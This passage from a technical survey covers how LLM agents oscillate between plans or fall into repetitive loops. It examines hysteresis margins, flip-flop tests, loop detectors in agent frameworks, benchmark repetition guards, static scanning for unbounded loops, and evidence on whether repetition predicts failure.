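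The limit comes from the area under half a sine wave, which is $2a/\omega$ for a wave of height $a$ and angular frequency $\omega$. Hägglund's *Industrial Applications of Automatic Performance Monitoring Tools* (2002) suggests setting $a$ to 1% of the signal's range and raising the alarm after more than ten disturbances.

In one paper mill, friction in a water valve made the pulp concentration swing by a few percent. The operators had missed the problem for a long time because their only display was a coarse bar graph. When the method was run on data from the mill, it gave an alarm after about three minutes.

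The alarm doesn't identify the cause. Hägglund notes that people often blame a sticking valve's oscillation on the controller's settings and reduce the gain. This makes the oscillation slower but doesn't stop it, because the valve still sticks.

For an agent choosing between two plans, the difference between their estimated costs could serve as the error, since it crosses zero whenever the other plan's estimate becomes the lower one. Although a small temperature error does little harm, ignoring small differences between plans would be a mistake, because an agent that always follows the plan with the lower estimate will switch completely over a tiny difference.

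### Two nearly equal plans

Suppose an agent has to convert ten files and can use tool A or tool B. Each tool takes 10 minutes per file, and switching tools takes 4 minutes. Before each file, the agent estimates how long each tool will take. Because the estimates are noisy, one tool appears to take 9.5 minutes and the other 10.5, and the tool that appears faster changes with each file.

If the agent always picks the tool with the lower estimate, it changes tools nine times. The conversions take 100 minutes and the changes take 36, for a total of 136.

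The agent could instead switch only if the estimated saving on all the remaining files exceeds a margin $M$:

$$\hat{c}_{\text{current}} - \hat{c}_{\text{other}} > M$$

Here $\hat{c}$ is the estimated time needed to finish the job with a given tool. With a margin of 4 minutes, the time a switch takes, the agent switches before the second file, when nine files remain and the other tool seems to save 9 minutes. It switches again with eight, seven, six and five files left. A margin of 10 minutes prevents all these switches, because the noise never produces an apparent saving above 9 minutes.

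| Rule | Changes of tool | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Always use the tool with the lower estimate | 9 | 136 minutes |
| Switch for a saving above 4 minutes | 5 | 120 minutes |
| Switch for a saving above 10 minutes | 0 | 100 minutes |

The margin therefore has to allow for errors in the estimates as well as the cost of switching.

A margin can also keep the agent on a tool that really has become slower. Suppose the estimates are now exact, and the agent starts with tool A, which slows to 11 minutes per file after the second file. Switching at once would give a total of 104 minutes: 20 for the first two files, 4 for the change and 80 for the remaining eight. But switching saves only 8 minutes on those eight files, not counting the change, so an agent with a 10-minute margin stays with tool A and takes 108 minutes.

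If tool A had slowed to 12 minutes per file, the saving would have been 16 minutes, and the agent would have switched immediately. For a single lasting change, the agent can lose at most 6 minutes by following the rule, because it acts on any saving above 10 minutes and the switch itself takes 4. This limit assumes that only time matters. If tool A began to corrupt the files, the agent should stop using it however small the saving.

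### When to reconsider a plan

Long before language models, researchers studied how often agents should reconsider their plans. In 1991, Kinny and Georgeff published experiments with agents on a simulated grid, where opportunities to score points appeared and disappeared. A bold agent finished its current plan before making another, while a cautious agent reconsidered as often as it could. Cautious agents did worse than bold ones when the world changed slowly, because they wasted time reconsidering, but better when it changed quickly, because they could drop outdated plans and take new opportunities.

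Rao and Georgeff, also in 1991, distinguished agents by what makes them give up an intention. A blindly committed agent keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded. A single-minded agent also gives up if it believes success has become impossible, and an open-minded agent gives up if it no longer has the goal. A blind or single-minded agent wouldn't switch plans just because another plan had a slightly lower estimate. Ideally, an agent would reconsider only when doing so would improve its plan, but it usually can't know that without reconsidering.

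*Learning When to Plan* (Paglieri, Cupiał et al., 2025) reports a similar comparison with a language model. Llama-3.3-70B played Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, and did a search task in which it could see only the nearby part of a network. It wrote a new plan at every step, at fixed longer intervals, or never. It did best in both tasks with an intermediate interval. In the search task, it also backtracked the most when it planned at every step.

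This fits the idea that constant replanning causes oscillation, but doesn't measure it directly. An agent at a dead end has to backtrack even if its plan was good. Planning at every step also produces longer prompts and more reasoning, which Paglieri and colleagues suggest may hurt performance in other ways. They include "subgoal oscillation" in a formula for the downsides of planning, but never calculate that part.

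When asked to plan "only when necessary", the model often planned at every step or not at all. Paglieri and colleagues then trained a smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, first on examples of planning at varied intervals and then with reinforcement learning in Crafter. Reinforcement learning raised the share of plans that the agent appropriately discarded from 35% to 41%, and the share it completed from 16% to 20%, as rated by an LLM judge. The trained agent scored slightly higher than the 70-billion-parameter model (0.387 against 0.379) and produced 85% fewer tokens.

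### A test for flip-flops

Howard (2025), in *The Irrational Machine*, proposes an explicit test for a robot that moves across a grid and frequently replans its route. The robot is flip-flopping if at least two of these four signs hold over a recent stretch of time:

- The first step of its plan keeps changing while the best two plans have nearly equal costs.
- Its choices of first step form an A-B-A-B pattern.
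- New plans rewrite much of the beginning of the old ones, but the costs hardly change.
- It gets closer to the goal only slowly, even though it replans often.

Two plans count as nearly equal if $c_2 \le (1+\eta)\,c_1$, where $c_1$ is the lower of the two plans' costs, $c_2$ is the higher, and $\eta$ is between 1% and 3%. To measure the rewriting, the program counts the steps it would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the beginning of one plan into that of the other, and divides this count by the length.

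The two signs overlap, because an A-B-A-B pattern is itself a series of changes in the first step. If the costs are close, alternation alone meets both conditions. A robot walking diagonally across an open grid could set off the test while making steady progress, because it moves right, up, right, up, and at most points several routes have exactly the same length. To avoid this false alarm, the program has to compare each new plan with the unfinished part of the previous one.

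The test can also miss wasteful switching. In the file-conversion example, the agent alternates between two tools, but their estimates of 9.5 and 10.5 minutes differ by more than 10%, so they don't count as nearly equal. The third sign is also absent, because each switch appears to save substantial time. The fourth is probably absent too, because the agent keeps finishing files. If the estimates were 9.9 and 10.1 minutes, the test would catch the same alternation. A designer has to match the tolerance for ties to the noise in the estimates.

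To stop the flip-flopping, Howard has the robot keep its current first step when the plans score about the same, commit to that step for several moves, and accept a new plan only if it scores better by a set margin. A fixed preference settles exact ties. The robot can break its commitment if it detects danger, learns something important, or finds a much better plan.

An agent can oscillate even when its estimates contain no noise. In one of Howard's examples, a robot always moves to the neighbouring cell with the lowest "fear" value. Cell A has a value of 0.1, and its lowest neighbour, B, has 0.3. B's other neighbours have 0.4, so the robot returns to A and keeps alternating between the two cells. Forbidding it to undo its last move for one turn breaks the cycle.

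In another example, the robot's priorities change while the map stays the same. A near miss makes it more averse to risk, so it chooses a long, safe route. The aversion then fades, and the robot returns to the short, risky one. Howard suggests smoothing such changes and using separate thresholds for switching in each direction, the same hysteresis used in the thermostat.

New information can justify a reversal. Howard's test applies to switching while the outside world stays the same, so a robot that turns back after discovering a serious hazard should not count as flip-flopping.

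Howard reports no results for the flip-flop test. The paper's only experiment simulates an agent looking for food on a 10×10 grid. The agent uses A*, a standard route-finding algorithm, rather than a language model. Howard notes that the published runs contain no rapid alternation. They show a different problem, in which the agent took long detours to avoid places where it had had bad experiences.

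### Why plans in prose are harder to compare

Howard's robot stores each plan as a list of moves with a numerical cost. A language model's plan might be "check the configuration first, then look at the parser", with no cost attached. If the model later writes "rule out a settings problem before touching the parsing code", the plan is the same, but a program that compares the text would classify it as new.

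Formal plans are easier to compare than prose plans. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) compared prose plans with plans in PDDL, a formal language for describing planning problems. It measured the share of steps that matched a step in a human-made plan, before and after the agents explored a website and planned again. The share fell from 79.6% to 65.0% for prose plans but stayed at about 85% for PDDL plans. However, the revised plans of both kinds helped the agents complete more subgoals, so a large change to a plan can be an improvement.

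The written plan may also differ from what the agent does. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) calls this the "Plan Declaration–Execution Gap". An agent could keep rewriting its plan while working steadily on one approach, or repeat the same plan while switching between approaches. A monitor therefore has to check the agent's actions as well as the plan.

*The Default Trap* (2026) describes a way to test whether a plan's wording affects the agent's next action. Each task has two useful pieces of information that the agent can read in either order. The researchers write two plans that differ in a single phrase, such as whether to prioritise hotel ratings or prices, and record which piece the agent reads first under each plan. They run the agent twice with each plan from the same starting point, and also run it without a plan. If the first action varies between identical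 runs, the wording can't have caused that variation.

Repeated runs could also stand in for the missing costs. If a model is given the same prompt ten times and chooses each of two plans five times, it has no stable preference between them. An even split suggests that a small change in the prompt could reverse the choice, though it doesn't show that the plans are equally good.

*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) measured how often models change their answer to a question when a user disagrees. A mildly worded contrary opinion had an effect about 40 percentage points larger when the model was close to undecided than when it was certain. In the most affected models, though, questions the model was certain about still accounted for about half of the total effect. The experiment tested answers, and plans may behave differently.

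The table shows what could replace each of Howard's signs for a language-model agent.

| Howard's sign | Possible substitute | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| First step changes when costs are close | Several runs from the same prompt give different first steps | Extra model calls |
| A-B-A-B pattern | An LLM judge gives plans with the same meaning the same label | The judge may confuse similar plans |
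| Large edits for little gain | The judge compares the expected benefits of the old and new plans | The estimates may be unreliable |
| Slow progress | Failing tests, unfinished items or another task-specific count | Many tasks have no such count |

An LLM judge can miss flip-flopping if it assesses each change of plan separately. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) includes instructions for a judge to find every change of plan, identify what triggered it, and decide whether the new plan is a sensible response. An agent could pass this check each time while switching back and forth between two plans, because each has a real drawback that makes the other look better. To catch the cycle, the judge also needs a list of the plans the agent has already dropped.

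The agent's prompt may not contain its earlier plans. In Paglieri and colleagues' setup, the program deletes the old plan from the prompt whenever the agent writes a new one. This saves space, but the prompt may then not show that the agent is returning to a plan it already dropped, so a monitor should keep its own record of the plans.

### Reversals that researchers have counted

Researchers have published very few direct measurements of plan reversals in language-model agents. There seems to be no general count of how often an agent drops one plan for another and then returns to the first without a good reason. Some agent programs have simple rules against alternating calls, and the LivePlan system checks a graph of the agent's plan for oscillation. The closest measurements come from code, where each edit leaves a record.

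*Your Wish Is My Commit* gave five models small programs that were already clean and had a simulated user ask ten times for further refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does). The researchers counted two kinds of reversal in functions, classes and similar elements. The table gives the averages per program for 50 short algorithms.

| Model | Elements added and later removed | Elements deleted and later restored |
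|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.5 | Between 0.02 and 1.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.38 | 0.02 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.72 | 0.02 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 7.78 | 1.32 |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.0 | Between 0.02 and 1.32 |

Elements that the agent removed and later restored are better evidence of oscillation than elements it added and later removed, because restoring an element means returning to something the agent had rejected. Removing an unnecessary addition can be a sensible correction. The published formula for removals would also count a function that the agent had only renamed.

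Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort on a binary-search program led to more removals and restorations. However, the user kept asking for changes the code didn't need, so the counts show how agents respond to that pressure. An agent working alone on a clear task may reverse itself less often.

*Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (2025) studied agents trying to fix software problems. It counted cases where an agent reverted an edit it had applied successfully, and found more of them in runs that failed to solve the problem. Reverting may not have caused the failures, because harder problems lead to more wrong attempts, and so to more edits worth undoing.

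Two agents can also oscillate when neither changes its own plan. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) had agents with different requirements take turns editing the same code. It counts a "redo" when one agent adds at least three lines, the other removes them, and the next turn restores them. Transcripts suggest that agents often mistook the other's work for a failed attempt at their own task. Seeing the edit history also made it easier for agents to restore their own earlier version. Each agent pursues the same goal throughout, so a monitor watching only one of them would have to compare versions of the shared files to detect the oscillation.

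A general measure for plans could start from an existing formula. *AgentCollab* (2026), a system that alternates between a small and a large model, measures the share of steps at which the program changes models. With plans in place of models, the formula would count every change of plan, so an agent that tried five plans once each would score the same as one that went A, B, A, B, A. Counting only returns separates them:

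$$R = \frac{\text{switches back to a plan the agent had dropped}}{\text{all switches between plans}}$$

The agent that tries five different plans scores 0 out of 4, and the agent that alternates scores 3 out of 4. Returning to a dropped plan is sometimes reasonable. For example, an agent may stop work on a database because it lacks a password, do something else until the user provides one, and then go back. To exclude such cases, the monitor has to check whether anything the agent learned before resuming the plan removed its reason for dropping it.

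## How do agent programs detect and limit loops?

The checks in working agent software are much simpler than comparing plans. They mostly count steps, dollars or identical tool calls, and the crudest don't take into account what the agent is doing.

### Caps on steps, time and money

Most agent frameworks let developers cap the number of steps an agent takes. LangGraph's default is 25, according to *The cognitive companion* (2026), a paper on monitoring agents. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives a cap of 50 as an example. Hou and colleagues list similar settings in LangChain, CrewAI and OpenAI's Agents SDK, which raises an error when a run exceeds its limit.

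A cap may not count what the developer expects. The *maxIterations* setting in TanStack, a toolkit for web developers, counts model turns, and one turn can contain many parallel tool calls. The accounting agent in Mandiant's report made more than four paid calls a second, so a cap on turns might not have stopped it early. Helper agents can also raise the total number of steps allowed, because each may have its own cap, as in Bui's OpenDev. If a main agent with 25 steps started one helper at every step, and each helper could take 25 steps, the run could reach 650 steps.

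Time limits can apply to a whole run or to a single call. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested models with much larger budgets than usual. On tasks with a working environment, their program ended any tool call that took more than 180 seconds, returned an error and let the agent continue. This limit stops a command that hangs, but it doesn't stop an agent from repeating a fast command.

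A spending limit would have suited the accounting agent better. At roughly $3 a call, a limit of $100 would have ended the run after about 33 calls. If calls run in parallel, though, the program has to reserve the money for each call before it starts. Otherwise, hundreds of calls could pass the spending check before the first charge registers.

Any cap is hard to set. McFadyen and colleagues found that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens increased average scores on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, by 11.7 percentage points. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software tasks, going from 16 million to 30 million added only 0.3 points. The same cap can cut off productive work on one kind of task and allow nearly useless work on another. Readers of published results often can't tell which happened. Of 61 sources the researchers checked for test conditions, 57 gave no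 turn cap and 42 gave no token limit.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends that when an agent reaches a cap, it should report its partial results, explain why it couldn't finish, and save its state so that someone can resume the task.

### Counting identical calls

A loop detector can react long before an agent reaches a cap. An early example is *Reflexion* (2023), by Shinn and colleagues, a method in which an agent writes notes on its failed attempts and then tries again. In household tasks, the program ended an attempt if the same action produced the same response for more than three cycles, or if the agent took more than 30 actions. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) ended runs in which an agent kept issuing identical or nearly identical commands without a significant change in context.

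Evaluators still use rules like these. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) counts an action as repetitive if the agent calls the same tool with the same arguments on at least three consecutive turns. One model did this in 12.4% of samples. The paper also flags consecutive pieces of the agent's reasoning if their word overlap is above 75%. An overlap rule like this might have caught o3-mini's repeated messages in *Vending-Bench*.

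OpenDev also catches repeats that aren't consecutive. For each call, it hashes the tool's name and arguments and adds the hash to a list of the 20 most recent. If any hash appears at least three times, the program skips the turn's tool calls and warns the agent to try a different approach. If the agent makes the same call again after the warning, the program pauses and asks the user to choose "Allow" or "Break". "Allow" lets the call through once, while "Break" gives the agent guidance and resets the loop. Bui added the pause because a model can ignore a warning but can't bypass a pause. The pseudocode in the same paper pauses without warning the agent first.

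As described, this rule would interrupt a lot of healthy work because it ignores the results of calls and anything the agent does between them. A coding agent that runs the same test command after each of three edits would trigger the rule on the third run, even if fewer tests failed each time.

Another problem with the printed pseudocode is that it checks the whole list on every turn instead of only the new call. After three identical calls in a row, each of the next 17 calls would also cause a pause, even if they were all different, because the three copies would still be on the list. The released program may well avoid this.

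OpenRouter's *Doom-loop detection* describes a detector for developers who reach models through the company's service. It counts a repeat only if the model has received the result and then makes the same call again, so five identical calls sent at once count as one. Using other tools in between doesn't reset the count, but changing the inputs does. The detector can record the event, warn the model, run one turn on a stronger model, block the call or end the run, and the developer chooses how many repeats trigger each response. OpenRouter says blocking alone isn't enough, because a model can keep retrying the blocked call.

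The coding agent built for *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a much milder design. After a long enough streak of identical calls, the program reminds the agent once to change its approach. The study kept this detector the same in all 176 settings it compared, so its results don't show how much the detector helped.

### Checking for several patterns

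The open-source coding agent OpenHands looks for five patterns. The table compares the thresholds in OpenHands' current documentation, *Stuck Detector*, with those in an older version of its code.

| Pattern | Current documentation | Older code |
|---|---|---|
| Same action with the same result | 4 or more times | Last 4 actions and results all match |
| Same action with an error | 3 or more times | Last 3 actions match and all give errors |
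| Agent talking to itself | 3 or more messages in a row | 3 identical messages with no tool result in between |
| Two action-result pairs alternating | 6 or more cycles | Last 6 steps alternate, which is 3 cycles |
| Repeated context-window errors | No number given | At least 10 context compressions, including 2 in direct succession |

Six full cycles take twelve steps, so either the alternation rule now allows twice as much repetition as it used to, or the documentation uses "cycles" to mean steps. The last pattern is a crude test for whether a program keeps compressing the context without freeing enough space, which is similar to the condition that Claude Code reports as thrashing.

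How a detector decides that two steps are the same matters as much as its threshold. OpenHands now compares the model's stated thought along with the action, so an agent can repeat an action undetected if it changes its explanation each time. *MIRAGE-Bench* describes an agent that changed its explanation in this way while repeatedly trying to click a missing button.

The older code compared shell results only by the command and its exit code, a number that shows whether the command succeeded. Changing timestamps in the output therefore didn't affect the comparison. But four progress checks that printed 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% would have counted as the same result, so an agent waiting for a job could have looked stuck.

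ZeroClaw, another agent program, has three rules, which ZeroClaw Labs' *Module loop_detector* describes:

- **Exact repeat:** the agent calls the same tool with the same arguments at least three times in a row.
- **Ping-pong:** two tools alternate for at least four cycles.
- **No progress:** the agent calls one tool at least five times with different arguments, and the result is identical each time.

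The program responds with a warning, then blocks the call, then ends the loop.

The no-progress rule can catch an agent that keeps rewording a web search and getting the same page, which a fingerprint of the call would miss. It can also flag an agent that searches five files for a function name and gets "no matches" every time, even though each search rules out a file. The exact-repeat rule ignores results, so it flags the third check on a server job even if the answer has changed to "done", which Chen and colleagues would not count as a loop. If the ping-pong rule compares only tool names, as its description suggests, four rounds of editing and testing are enough to trigger it.

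Agents that operate a screen need looser matching, because two clicks on the same button rarely land on the same pixel. *CANDID* treats nearby clicks as the same action but requires typed text to match in full. It ignores the distance and direction of scrolling, so an agent reading a long page can look as if it is repeating itself. In the second stage, a model checks whether the agent has stalled, in order to reject these false alarms.

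*AgentLoop* allows repeated calls. It keeps a list of what the user's request requires and checks whether new results add useful evidence. It then decides whether the agent should make another call, write its answer or stop.

### A detector that allows for waiting

The following invented detector combines several of these ideas. It compares calls together with their results, and it separately handles tools that check on a job.

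```
LIMIT  = 3
WINDOW = 20

after each tool call:
    if the tool is on the polling list:
        if the agent has waited past the tool's deadline:
            raise alarm "waited too long"
        stop here

    step = hash(tool, arguments, clean(result), files_before_call)
    add step to history, keeping the last WINDOW entries

    if history contains this step LIMIT times:
        raise alarm "repeated step"
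```

`clean` removes details such as timestamps from the result, and `files_before_call` is a hash of the project's files just before the call. The hash changes when the files change, so running a test on a new version counts as a new step even if the failure message is the same.

In the earlier example of an agent switching between two versions of a file, this detector ignores the three checks on the server job. It also doesn't flag the switching, because the agent tests each version only twice before moving on to the server job. If the agent had gone back to version A and tested it a third time, at step 10, the detector would have raised an alarm.

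This check misses cycles longer than nine steps, because it looks for three copies of a step in a window of 20, and three copies ten steps apart would need 21 entries. A longer window would help, and it wouldn't add many false alarms because the steps have to match so closely. OpenDev has the same limit, but a longer window would add more false alarms there because its matching is looser.

Anything that changes the files can also hide a loop. If each test run adds a line to a log inside the project, every step looks new, so the developer has to exclude such files from the hash. The polling list is also hard to apply when agents check on jobs through a general shell command, as many do, because exempting the whole shell would hide most loops in a coding agent. OpenRouter's detector lets developers write a small function for each tool that picks out the inputs that matter or skips a particular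 call. The function could ignore a timestamp in a search, or exempt only the command that checks the job.

| Rule | Loops it can miss | Healthy work it can flag |
|---|---|---|
| OpenDev: same call 3 times in the last 20 | Reworded queries, timestamps in the call, cycles of ten or more steps | Rerunning one test command after each edit |
| OpenHands: same action and result 4 times | Reworded queries or thoughts, timestamps in the result, cycles of three or more steps (a separate rule covers two) | Checking a job that is still running |
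| ZeroClaw: same tool and result 5 times | Timestamps in the result, reworded queries with slightly different results | Ruling out files one by one |
| OpenRouter: same call on later turns | Reworded queries, timestamps in the call, one tool alternating between two inputs | Rerunning one test command after each edit |
| Invented detector | Reworded queries, timestamps that `clean` doesn't recognise, cycles of ten or more steps | Checking a job through a tool that isn't on the polling list |

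### Asking a model whether answers repeat

Counting identical text works badly when an agent can reword the same answer many times. McFadyen and colleagues had this problem because they let each model submit up to 999 answers per run. Their repetition guard used a small model, GPT-4o-mini, to compare the answers.

Each time the agent submits an answer, the guard counts the latest consecutive turns that contain only submissions. If there are at least three, it sends all those submissions to GPT-4o-mini to judge whether they mean the same thing. The run ends if the reply is "SAME" and continues if it is "DIFFERENT". Using another tool normally restarts the count. On FrontierMath, the guard instead compares all the submissions in the run, because models often do long calculations between answers.

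The researchers tested the models under two conditions. In one, the program only acknowledged each answer. In the other, it reported whether the answer was right or, on HealthBench (a set of medical conversations), how many points the answer earned. The table shows how runs ended.

| Benchmark | No feedback: guard ended the run | Feedback: solved | Feedback: guard ended the run | Feedback: tokens ran out |
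|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 94.2% | 64.7% | 30.3% | 5.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 98.1% | 49.5% | 46.2% | 4.2% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 92.1% | 68.7% | 31.0% | 0.3% |
| Terminal-Bench | 65.5% | 65.8% | 21.0% | 13.2% |
| HealthBench | 100.0% | 0.0% | 99.5% | 0.5% |

Without feedback, it is reasonable for a model to repeat a correct answer, so the first column is weak evidence that models were stuck. The runs with feedback are stronger evidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, models ended 46.2% of these runs by repeating themselves, even though the program had told them that their answers were wrong. The HealthBench figure is less striking because only a perfect score counted as solved, and no model achieved one.

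The guard can change a benchmark's scores as well as its cost. On most of these benchmarks, a run counts as solved if any submission is correct, so ending it early can lower its score but never raise it. FrontierMath answers are short Python functions, and the judge, GPT-4o-mini, could mistake three functions for the same answer when they differ in one important number. The risk is lower on the two software benchmarks, because tests grade the agent's files, which are unlikely to change between submissions if the agent runs no commands. McFadyen and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's reliability, and so the guard's strictness, may vary between benchmarks.

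The guard could raise scores if only the last submission counted, because stopping early could protect a good answer from later changes. On HealthBench, models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. The guard also makes scores at large budgets harder to interpret. HealthBench runs could use up to 10 million tokens, but the guard ended every run without feedback before its tokens ran out. If scores stay flat at large budgets, the models may have had nothing new to try, or the guard may have stopped them before they tried it. Distinguishing between these explanations would require runs without the guard.

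### Finding unbounded loops before a run

All the checks so far need a running agent. Hou and colleagues' IAL-Scan instead searches an agent's source code for cycles that could continue without limit (the initials stand for "infinite agentic loop"). It works on Python projects built with any of eight common frameworks, in these steps:

1. Read the code and record every loop, model call, tool call, exit and limit, along with anything that grows on each pass, such as the message history.
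2. Add connections that the framework creates behind the scenes, such as a link in LangGraph from a model to a tool and back.
3. Draw all of this as a graph and find the groups of nodes in which every node can be reached from every other. Each group is a possible cycle.
4. Discard cycles that no agent can enter, or that do nothing costly, and familiar harmless ones such as reading a list page by page.
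5. Work out what decides whether the cycle continues: a fixed rule, the model's output, a tool's result, an error or something outside the program.
6. Check whether a firm limit covers the whole cycle. A turn cap on an inner agent doesn't count if an outer loop can keep restarting that agent.
7. Give the remaining cases to a language model, GPT-5.5, which can only remove warnings, never add them.

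One of the confirmed faults is in Bisheng, an open-source project, in code that sends requests to models from the company Moonshot. In simplified form, it does this:

```
reason = none
while reason is none or reason is "tool_calls":
    reply  = ask_model(messages)
    reason = reply.finish_reason
    for call in reply.tool_calls:
        if call is a web search:
            add the reply and the search details to messages
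        else:
            break
return reply
```

The outer loop continues as long as the model's output contains tool calls. IAL-Scan records the loop, the costly model call and the growing list of messages. It also finds an exit, but doesn't count it as a limit because the exit depends on the model's output. The code doesn't limit the number of calls or the time, so IAL-Scan reports a fault.

The `break` exits only the inner loop, so it is not a second way out of the outer one. If the model first calls a tool other than web search, the code adds nothing to the messages and the outer loop sends the same prompt again. If the model then responded the same way each time, the outer loop would never end.

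Of the 74 faults IAL-Scan reported, 68 were real. The most common of these were retries without a limit (17), repeated tool calls without a limit (16) and conversations between agents with no cap on turns (14). The other six were false alarms, in which the tool found a real cycle but failed to detect its limit, such as a framework's default of three iterations.

Much of this precision comes from the language model in the last step. Without it, the tool would have reported 340 cases, 272 of them wrong. But the model's judgement varies. In three runs on the same code, the earlier steps produced the same 340 cases each time, but 68, 64 and 60 real faults remained after the last step.

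A general coding agent did worse. Hou and colleagues gave OpenAI's Codex up to three minutes for each of 264 projects, and it found 50 of the 68 faults while raising 140 warnings in total. The extra warnings from Codex and from a simpler use of GPT-5.5 included seven real faults that IAL-Scan had missed. Counting those, IAL-Scan's recall would be 68 of 75, or about 91%. Its true recall could be much lower, because the 264 projects were only those where its earlier steps had already found something. The comparison therefore couldn't reveal faults it had missed in the other 6,285 projects it scanned.

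### Why no tool can decide this for every program

A perfect version of IAL-Scan is impossible, because no program can decide for every other program whether it will eventually stop. This result, known as the halting problem, goes back to Alan Turing's work in 1936. Suppose a program H could always decide correctly. Someone could then write a program D that takes the code of any program and uses H to check whether that program stops when given its own code as input. D then runs forever if H's output is yes, and stops if it is no. When D is given its own code, H's output about D is wrong either way, so H can't exist.

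It can still be possible to prove that a particular program stops. For example, a loop that runs at most 25 times will end if each pass ends. Agents are harder to analyze in practice because their source code doesn't contain the model's replies or the results of its tools. Reading the Bisheng code therefore can't show whether it will stop after one call or continue for thousands.

IAL-Scan therefore makes an easier check, which is whether some limit would stop the cycle whatever the model outputs. Without such a limit, the cycle could continue indefinitely, although it may never do so in practice. Even this check can't be perfect, because a limit can depend on a counter that another part of the program resets. The tool looks for known forms of limit, and it can make mistakes when a project uses its own scheduler or stops on some outside condition.

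Adding a limit is much easier than proving that an agent will stop without one. Hou and colleagues recommend that frameworks set a default budget for every cycle, apply it across all the agents and tools involved, and warn developers about any cycle the budget doesn't cover.

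## Does repetition predict failure?

The detectors described so far treat repetition as a warning sign. Repeated calls waste steps, but an agent can still finish its task after making several of them. Stopping looping runs early saves money if they almost always fail, but it discards useful work if many of them would recover. Studies comparing failed and successful runs have reached different results, partly because they count different things as repetition.

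### Runs with and without loops

Chen and colleagues measured how often six models failed on CodeGym while the program compressed their histories. On average, 59.5% of runs with a loop failed, compared with 33.4% of runs without one. All six models failed more often in runs with a loop, but the size of the gap varied. Qwen3-8B failed 85% of its looping runs and 68% of the others, while Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 48% and 12%.

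How useful this is to a monitor depends on how often the model fails overall. Qwen3-8B looped in 57.3% of its compressed runs, so these rates imply that it failed about 78% of the time overall. If a monitor flagged every looping run, 85% of the flagged runs would be failures, which is only 1.09 times the overall rate. Gemini 3.1 Pro looped in 61.9% of its runs on tasks long enough to trigger compression. If that rate applies here, it failed about 34% of the time overall. Only 48% of its flagged runs would be failures, but that is about 1.4 times its overall rate.

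The results in *Stop Going in Circles* look much stronger. Its agent was Jev, a small, fast model that scores a list of permitted actions without writing out any reasoning. As before, the third use of an action in the same state counts as a repeat. The lifts in the table are calculated from the published counts.

| Tasks | Runs with a repeated step | Failures among them | Failures among other runs | Lift |
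|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks | 44 of 134 | 30 (68%) | 0 of 90 | 3.0 |
| Finding objects with a map | 64 of 100 | 61 (95%) | 0 of 36 | 1.6 |
| Cooking game | 51 of 100 | 44 (86%) | 2 of 49 | 1.9 |

All but 2 of the 137 failures contained at least one repeated step. However, 134 of the failures happened because Jev used up its limit of 100 actions. An agent that is stuck and must keep choosing from a short list of actions until step 100 will almost inevitably repeat itself. In the failed map tasks, 88% of all steps were repeats. These counts cover whole runs, including everything the agent did after it got stuck, so a monitor watching only the first 20 steps would have much less evidence.

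### Successful runs that repeat themselves

In *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, Jha, Arora and colleagues (2026) studied agents that diagnose failures in cloud software from recorded logs, measurements and configuration changes. They classified the agents' mistakes using MAST, a list of 14 failure types that Cemri and colleagues published in 2025. One type is step repetition, in which an agent repeats earlier steps without making progress.

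For Gemini 3 Flash, step repetition appeared in 71% of successful runs and 59% of failed ones. These figures may be swapped, because the paper lists successful runs first in this comparison but failed runs first in the one just before it. Either way, the difference is too small for repetition to be a good sign of failure. Incorrect verification, in which an agent checks a wrong answer and approves it, was a much better sign. It appeared in 66% of the model's failed runs and 14% of its successful ones.

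Jha and colleagues suggest that some repetition is a natural part of exploring a problem. But the vast majority of the repeated tool calls they examined were retries of a failed call, and they saw no productive reanalysis of data the agent had already fetched. Both can be true, because an agent that gets a tool's arguments wrong four times and right the fifth has wasted four calls but can still reach the correct diagnosis.

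Step repetition is also the largest category in Jha and colleagues' breakdown of MAST labels, at 15.7%. The percentages for the 14 types add up to 100, so this is a share of all labels. A developer can't infer from it how many runs contain repetition or how likely a repetitive run is to fail.

The weaker models in the study repeated themselves more. GPT-OSS-120B had 86 instances of step repetition, compared with 36 for Gemini 3 Flash, and diagnosed far fewer incidents correctly. Repetition can therefore correlate with failure across models even if it hardly distinguishes successful runs from failed ones within a single model.

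### Loop ratios across models

*TIDE* allows a broader comparison because it reports the loop ratio (the share of actions that repeat the last cycle) for 17 models in five environments. The table shows some results for FrozenLake, a game where the agent must cross a grid without falling into a hole.

| Model | Loop ratio | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 63.3% | 6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 37.7% | 61% |
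| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 32.0% | 59% |
| Phi-4 | 24.3% | 66% |
| GLM-4-9B-Chat | 16.7% | 10% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 5.4% | 12% |
| GLM-4-32B-0414 | 5.1% | 67% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.0% | 97% |

The model that looped most did worst and the one that looped least did best, but looping and success were only weakly related among the other models. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct spent more than a third of its actions looping and solved 61% of the tasks, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rarely looped and solved 12%. This may be because falling into a hole normally ends the game, so a careless agent can fail before it has time to loop.

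*TIDE* also compares tasks within a model. For four models on FrozenLake, tasks with more looping tended to have lower scores for quick success, but some tasks with hardly any looping also scored badly. *TIDE* concludes that avoiding loops is necessary for the best performance but doesn't guarantee it.

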